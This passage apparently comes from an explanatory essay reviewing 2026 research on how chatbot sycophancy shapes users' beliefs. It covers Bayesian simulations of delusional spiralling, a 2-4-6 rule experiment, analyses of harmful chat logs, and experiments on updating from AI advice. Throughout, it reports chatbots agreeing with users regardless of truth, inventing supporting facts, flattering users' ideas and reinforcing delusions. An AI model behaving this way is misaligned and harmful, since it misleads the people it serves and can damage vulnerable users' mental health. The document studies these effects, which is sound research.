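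This safeguard works for beliefs about how a system behaves, because a designer can check them against the system, but tastes have no such standard of correctness. If the journalist comes to like app A's layout because the assistant keeps opening it, neither her earlier indifference nor her new liking is a mistake. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change but fixes all the changes before the interaction begins. This makes the mathematics manageable, but it excludes cases like the journalist's, in which the assistant changes the user's preferences.

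A designer also cannot rely on users to notice when an assistant is steering them. The people who used the robot arm did not notice that they had improved, so they might not have noticed if the robot had taught them something false. In the example of the two apps, the assistant could guard against a false impression by assigning recordings to the apps at random while the journalist is still learning. If one app turned out to be worse, however, this would leave her with some useless transcripts.

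## How users' beliefs change when a chatbot is the source

The assistants considered so far could shape the journalist's beliefs only through transcripts, which still depended on how well the apps worked. If she asks a chatbot about the apps, she learns from its reply, which may depend on what she has just said. A chatbot is *sycophantic* if it tends to agree with its user's opinions whether or not they are true. Chatbots become sycophantic partly because developers train them on people's ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. To predict what she will believe next, a user model has to specify how much weight she gives each reply and whether she takes the chatbot's sycophancy into account.

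### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

Some people have come out of long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish things, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether this requires bad reasoning. Their simulated user applies Bayes' rule without error. She wants to know which of two statements is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

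1. The user states an opinion, choosing each statement with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each supports the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
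4. The user updates her belief.

The *naive user* assumes that the chatbot is impartial (π = 0). She treats every reported fact as evidence with odds of 1.5 to 1, so she becomes 99 per cent sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π.

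The settings imply that fewer than 0.8 per cent of naive users spiral with an impartial chatbot. When π = 1, half of them spiral, because the chatbot only repeats their opinions back to them. Even π = 0.1 produced significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π for real chatbots at 50 to 70 per cent.

The danger comes from feedback. If p is the user's belief in the falsehood, the next reply supports the falsehood with probability

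πp + (1 − π) × 0.4

With π = 0.5, the probability that a reply supports the falsehood is 0.45 for an undecided user, so replies are still slightly more likely to support the truth. Once she is more than 60 per cent sure of the falsehood, replies are more likely to support it, and each one that strengthens her belief makes another more likely. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion, also misled some users, but fewer at every value of π above zero.

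### Two remedies

Chandra and colleagues first stopped the chatbot from inventing facts. It could still choose which of its two facts to report, and at least one of them supports the falsehood 64 per cent of the time, whereas a fact picked at random supports it 40 per cent of the time. Spirals became less common, but their frequency still rose with π.

The second remedy was to warn the user. The *informed user* knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and estimates π and the truth together from the replies. She spiralled far less often than the naive user, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the chatbot agreed so often that she noticed and stopped trusting it.

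When the researchers combined the remedies, spirals were still rarer than for naive users, but a truthful chatbot misled the informed user more often than one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect. A truthful chatbot sometimes has no fact that supports the user's view, so it occasionally contradicts her and looks more impartial than it is.

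These remaining risks are small. Bayes' rule implies that if a user starts undecided and her model of the chatbot is correct, she reaches 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the chatbots she considered possible. The researchers reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

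### Three agreements

This example is not from the paper. Suppose the journalist is 60 per cent sure of a false claim, that app A compresses her recordings, and a chatbot agrees with her three times. She thinks it would agree 80 per cent of the time if she were right and 20 per cent if she were wrong, so she treats each agreement as 4-to-1 evidence that she is right. But half of its replies agree with her regardless, and only the other half follow the pattern she expects. It would agree 90 per cent of the time if she were right and 60 per cent if she were wrong, so the correct odds are only 1.5 to 1. The last column shows a delta-rule user who moves 30 per cent of the way towards certainty with each agreement.

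| Agreements | Naive Bayesian (4 to 1) | Informed Bayesian (1.5 to 1) | Delta rule (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 86% | 69% | 72% |
| 2 | 96% | 77% | 80% |
| 3 | 99% | 84% | 86% |

The last two columns are nearly the same because a modest fixed step and heavily discounted evidence both raise a belief gradually. But the delta-rule user has not discounted anything. Her rule contains no estimate of the chatbot's reliability, so she cannot use a warning about sycophancy to revise her belief. The naive Bayesian can use the warning to reassess all three replies, and her belief falls from 99 to 84 per cent. The informed Bayesian has already allowed for sycophancy and needs evidence from another source.

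A late disagreement would also distinguish the last two users. After ten agreements, both are 99 per cent sure. If the chatbot then disagrees once, the informed Bayesian drops to 96 per cent and the delta-rule user to 69 per cent.

The journalist's choice of app would reveal much less. If compression would cut app A's success rate from 64 to 32 per cent, and app B's is 46 per cent, the softmax rule with β = 5 predicts that she will open app A 34 per cent of the time if she is a naive Bayesian, 39 per cent if she is an informed one and 38 per cent if she is a delta-rule user. To learn what a chatbot has led her to believe, an assistant will have to ask her.

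### Examples that fit the user's guess

A chatbot can mislead a user without trying to persuade her, by giving her the examples she would expect to see if she were right. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze how this affects a Bayesian user who treats the examples as independent evidence. Suppose many users each give a false rule a probability of 0.6, and each names a rule with probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then gives each user an example drawn from the rule she named. Some users become surer of the false rule and others less sure, but their average belief in it stays at 0.6 because the examples contain no new information about the world. If the chatbot keeps drawing examples from the same rule, each user becomes increasingly confident in the rule she first named.

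Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people who were trying to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was three even numbers, but people could easily guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, people stated a rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them a new sequence.

| Chatbot's sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
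|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. However, most of the difference in confidence between people who used the ordinary chatbot and those who saw random sequences arose because the random sequences lowered confidence, rather than because the chatbot raised it. Dropouts may also have distorted the comparison, since 16 per cent of the people who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those who saw confirming ones. The task was also a five-minute puzzle with little at stake. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which short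 conversations with agreeable chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

### Conversations that went wrong

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own account or their family's. A language model labelled each message, and its labels agreed moderately well with human judgements on a sample of 560.

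More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or her ideas. About 15.5 per cent of users' messages showed delusional thinking. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

These figures can't show how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether sycophancy distinguishes these conversations from harmless ones. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They had no comparison group of unharmed users, whose chatbots may have been just as sycophantic. Their definition of sycophancy also includes restating what the user said, which chatbots do in harmless conversations.

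Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same messages to study who was influencing whom. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to do so, and this influence fades by a fixed fraction per turn, as the weight of old outcomes does under the delta rule. Leaving out the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit significantly worse, although log-likelihood fell by only about 0.008 per user message. On average, the chatbot's earlier endorsements multiplied the odds that a user's message would endorse a delusion by about 1.5.

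The chatbot's influence on itself was stronger. On average, its earlier endorsements about tripled the odds that it would make another, and the effect of each endorsement fell by half after 2.5 of the chatbot's turns. Chandra and colleagues' simulations omit this influence because their chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion.

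Their evidence concerns the order of messages, so a third factor, such as a change of topic, could have influenced both the user's and the chatbot's messages. The labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. For about a third of the user messages that the automatic labeller flagged as delusional, a majority of human raters disagreed.

### How far advice moves people

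Controlled experiments can measure beliefs directly by asking people for them before and after they receive advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people look at 160 photographs of faces and state the probability that each person pictured was over 21. An AI system then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and people could revise their answers. The AI was correct about 76 per cent of the time, and people's first answers were on the correct side of one half 62 per cent of the time.

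People left their answer unchanged 78.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers fitted a flexible version of Bayes' rule, the weight on the advice was 0.51, whereas exact Bayesian updating uses a weight of 1. Advice that should have counted as odds of 2.75 to 1 counted as about 1.7 to 1. This average combines two opposite errors. The table shows what happened when the AI said "Over 21" to people who had thought otherwise, next to what Bayes' rule gives for typical starting beliefs.

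| Belief that the person was over 21, before the advice | Average change | Change under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50% | +8 points | about +24 |
| At most 10% (average 2.5%) | +29 points | about +4 |

People who were unsure moved too little, and people who were nearly certain moved far too much. A simpler rule captured 91 per cent of the predictable variation in people's answers, compared with 42 per cent for the flexible Bayesian rule. If the advice agrees with a person's view, her belief stays the same. If it contradicts her view,

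new belief = 0.44 × old belief + 0.56 × 0.5

This is a delta rule that moves her belief towards 50 per cent, and only when she meets disagreement. If a chatbot only ever agreed with the journalist, she would stay 60 per cent sure. When the researchers let each person have her own thresholds for what counts as disagreement, this kind of rule best predicted 62 per cent of people, and the Bayesian one best predicted the other 38 per cent.

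The Bayesian figures assume that the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's own. If a face looks misleadingly young to both the person and the AI, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than its overall accuracy suggests. Kovach and colleagues point out that, without this assumption, almost any change in belief is consistent with Bayes' rule, except a move away from complete certainty. Telling half the participants the AI's accuracy made little difference to how they updated their beliefs.

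People are also slow to revise their beliefs about the AI itself. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel plans and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. Participants first said how one correct or incorrect answer would change their opinion of the assistant, which let the researchers calculate a Bayesian step for each person. For example, if someone gives the assistant a 60 per cent chance of being right and says that a correct answer would raise this to 64 per cent, her Bayesian step is 4 points. On average, participants moved only about half of their Bayesian step (0.52). That estimate uses fewer than half of the trials, because many participants' forecasts failed the coherence checks.

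Opinions also carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher a person rated the assistant at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but a Bayesian who thinks that one system's abilities tend to go together would also carry over some of their opinion. A general chatbot's good grammar corrections may therefore make users more likely to believe its claims about vaccines.

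### Can an ideal user stand in for a real one?

Simulations of ideal users show what can happen, but real users may behave quite differently. Chandra and colleagues answer that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot, so if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it should be no surprise that people are. This is a good reply to anyone who blames spirals on lazy thinking, but it doesn't establish a strict limit. The naive user in the simulations reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, and a person who ignores the chatbot's agreement, as many people did with the photographs, is safer than that user.

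Slow updating also offers some protection. If each reply moved the naive user's log-odds by half as much, she would need 23 more facts for the falsehood than against it, rather than 12, to become 99 per cent sure. Slower updating would also delay her recovery if later replies favoured the truth.

The informed user is closer to ideal, but she can learn only from the chatbot, whereas the journalist could ask a colleague about app A or compare a file's size before and after uploading it. But suspicion does not always protect real people the way it protects the informed user. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. They also cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical while others welcomed it.

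The photograph experiment can't show how agreement affects beliefs in a long conversation, because people received only one short piece of advice about each face. A chatbot that agrees with someone for weeks also supplies arguments, examples and praise, and no experiment described here has measured how a person's stated beliefs change over weeks.
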